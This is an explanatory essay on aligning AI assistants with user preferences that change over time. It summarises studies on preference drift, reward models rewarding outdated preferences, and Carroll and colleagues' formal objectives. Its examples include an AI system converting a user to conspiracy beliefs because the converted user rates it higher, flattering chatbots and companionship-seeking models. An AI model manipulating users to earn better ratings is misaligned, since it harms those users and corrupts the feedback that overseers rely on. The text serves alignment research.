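Users know more when they judge advice later, which makes the later judgement seem more trustworthy, but they may also want different things by then. Suppose someone who values free time asks an assistant about a job offer, and it recommends the job with shorter hours. Six months later they have a child, care more about income and rate the advice as poor. The rating is sincere, but the advice was good given what they wanted when they asked.

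Data on how often this happens are scarce, but Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some in *HorizonBench*. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about their everyday preferences, such as food, planning and attitudes to risk. Each time, they also named something new they intended to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

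The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Of 470 events, 17.5% met this definition (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by an average of 3.64 points.

So large changes within two weeks are neither universal nor rare. The participants picked preferences they thought the event might affect, so their other preferences were probably more stable. The 17.5% also includes every shift of the required size, with no deduction for how often people's answers shift that much when nothing has happened. The study followed life events, so it did not measure how much an assistant changes what people want.

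Li and colleagues used these figures to generate six-month conversation histories for simulated users, and tested whether language models detect such changes. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in which the assistant answers with questions. She then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but never says so. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user's current preferences. The questions were selected to be hard, and the best of 25 models answered 52.8% of them correctly. All 25 chose the reply that suited the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers.

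A reward model could make the same mistake. If it learns from January's ratings that a user likes being answered with questions, it may keep rewarding that style in June even if the user's preference has changed. Two of the newest models became 11 to 22 points more accurate when one added sentence stated the change, so asking users now and then whether their preferences have changed may be enough. In a follow-up survey, the developer could ask "Was this good advice given what you wanted then?" and "Would you want the same advice now?" Someone whose priorities have changed can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

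### When the assistant has changed the user

Asking two questions works less well if the assistant caused the change. Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right. If that conviction lasts, someone might lose a friend, feel justified and still rate the advice highly a month later. A customer who bought the wrong television finds out by using it, but this user may never encounter anything that contradicts the advice. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models also increased people's desire for AI companionship, which could make them more satisfied with such a model in future.

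Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They add to the usual model of sequential decisions a variable $\theta_t$, which stands for everything that affects how the user evaluates things at step $t$, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The same action can then receive different rewards depending on which version of the user does the judging. Over $H$ steps, three ways of adding up the rewards are

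$$U_{\text{start}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \quad U_{\text{moment}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \quad U_{\text{end}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, and the first one turns him into a believer. The original Bob values each showing at −100, and the converted Bob values each at +100. If the system shows him three, the total is −300 by the original Bob's values and +300 by the converted Bob's. If Bob judges each showing as it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

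A long-term survey is closest to $U_{\text{end}}$, which uses a judgement made at the end. Carroll and colleagues consider this objective especially open to manipulation because the original Bob's objection disappears completely. The system has to show Bob only one conspiracy theory for converting him to be worthwhile, compared with at least three when judgements are made at each moment.

They argue that ordinary preference training also resembles $U_{\text{end}}$, on a much shorter timescale. Raters choose between replies after reading them, when a persuasive reply may already have changed their minds, so per-reply labels are not a safe alternative to later judgements.

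A longer planning horizon can increase or reduce a recommender's incentive to influence people. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it because it destroys users' trust. But a longer horizon also allows slower forms of influence and more time to benefit from them. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which a user can change from one state to another but not back. They prove that influencing the user becomes the best strategy over a long enough horizon if the changed user gives higher average rewards than the unchanged one ever could.

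They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It can pay to change the user into someone easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | Earlier objections to the influence count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The assistant may hold back a genuine change of mind |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help the user change for the better, and may still influence them badly |
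| The user at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often the only permitted choice is to do nothing |
| The user at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Influence that pays off immediately remains, and the assistant is less capable |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and the assistant may still change the user into someone else |
| Every possible version, none of them worse off than without the assistant | Often the only permitted choice is to do nothing |

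Trusting the original user can go badly wrong, even if it may sound cautious. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his original wishes encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds he hates the life. By the original Derek's standards, the assistant should still keep encouraging him.

The last objective in the table is the most useful as a test. An assistant passes if every version of the user, before and after any influence, considers its behaviour at least as good as having no assistant. Teaching someone to read a balance sheet would probably pass, because they would approve both before and after learning. Converting Bob fails because he objects to it before he is converted.

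A developer can approximate this test by recording what users want before they start, asking them to judge the assistant's behaviour at the time and again some weeks later, and training only on behaviour that all three support. A randomly chosen group without the assistant would show how much people's wishes change anyway. If the two groups come to want different things, the assistant has influenced its users, though the comparison doesn't show whether the influence was good. The developer also can't survey the people a user might have become but didn't.

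Users can make some of the choice. In the well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, users choose the assistant's role, and the assistant has to justify any disagreement. Someone could ask it in January to push them through marathon training, so that their January goal still carries some weight when they are tired in March. Anderson and colleagues also let users overrule the assistant at any time, to avoid paternalism. That protects a runner who has good reasons to stop, but it leaves the final decision to the runner in March, whom the assistant has had two months to influence.
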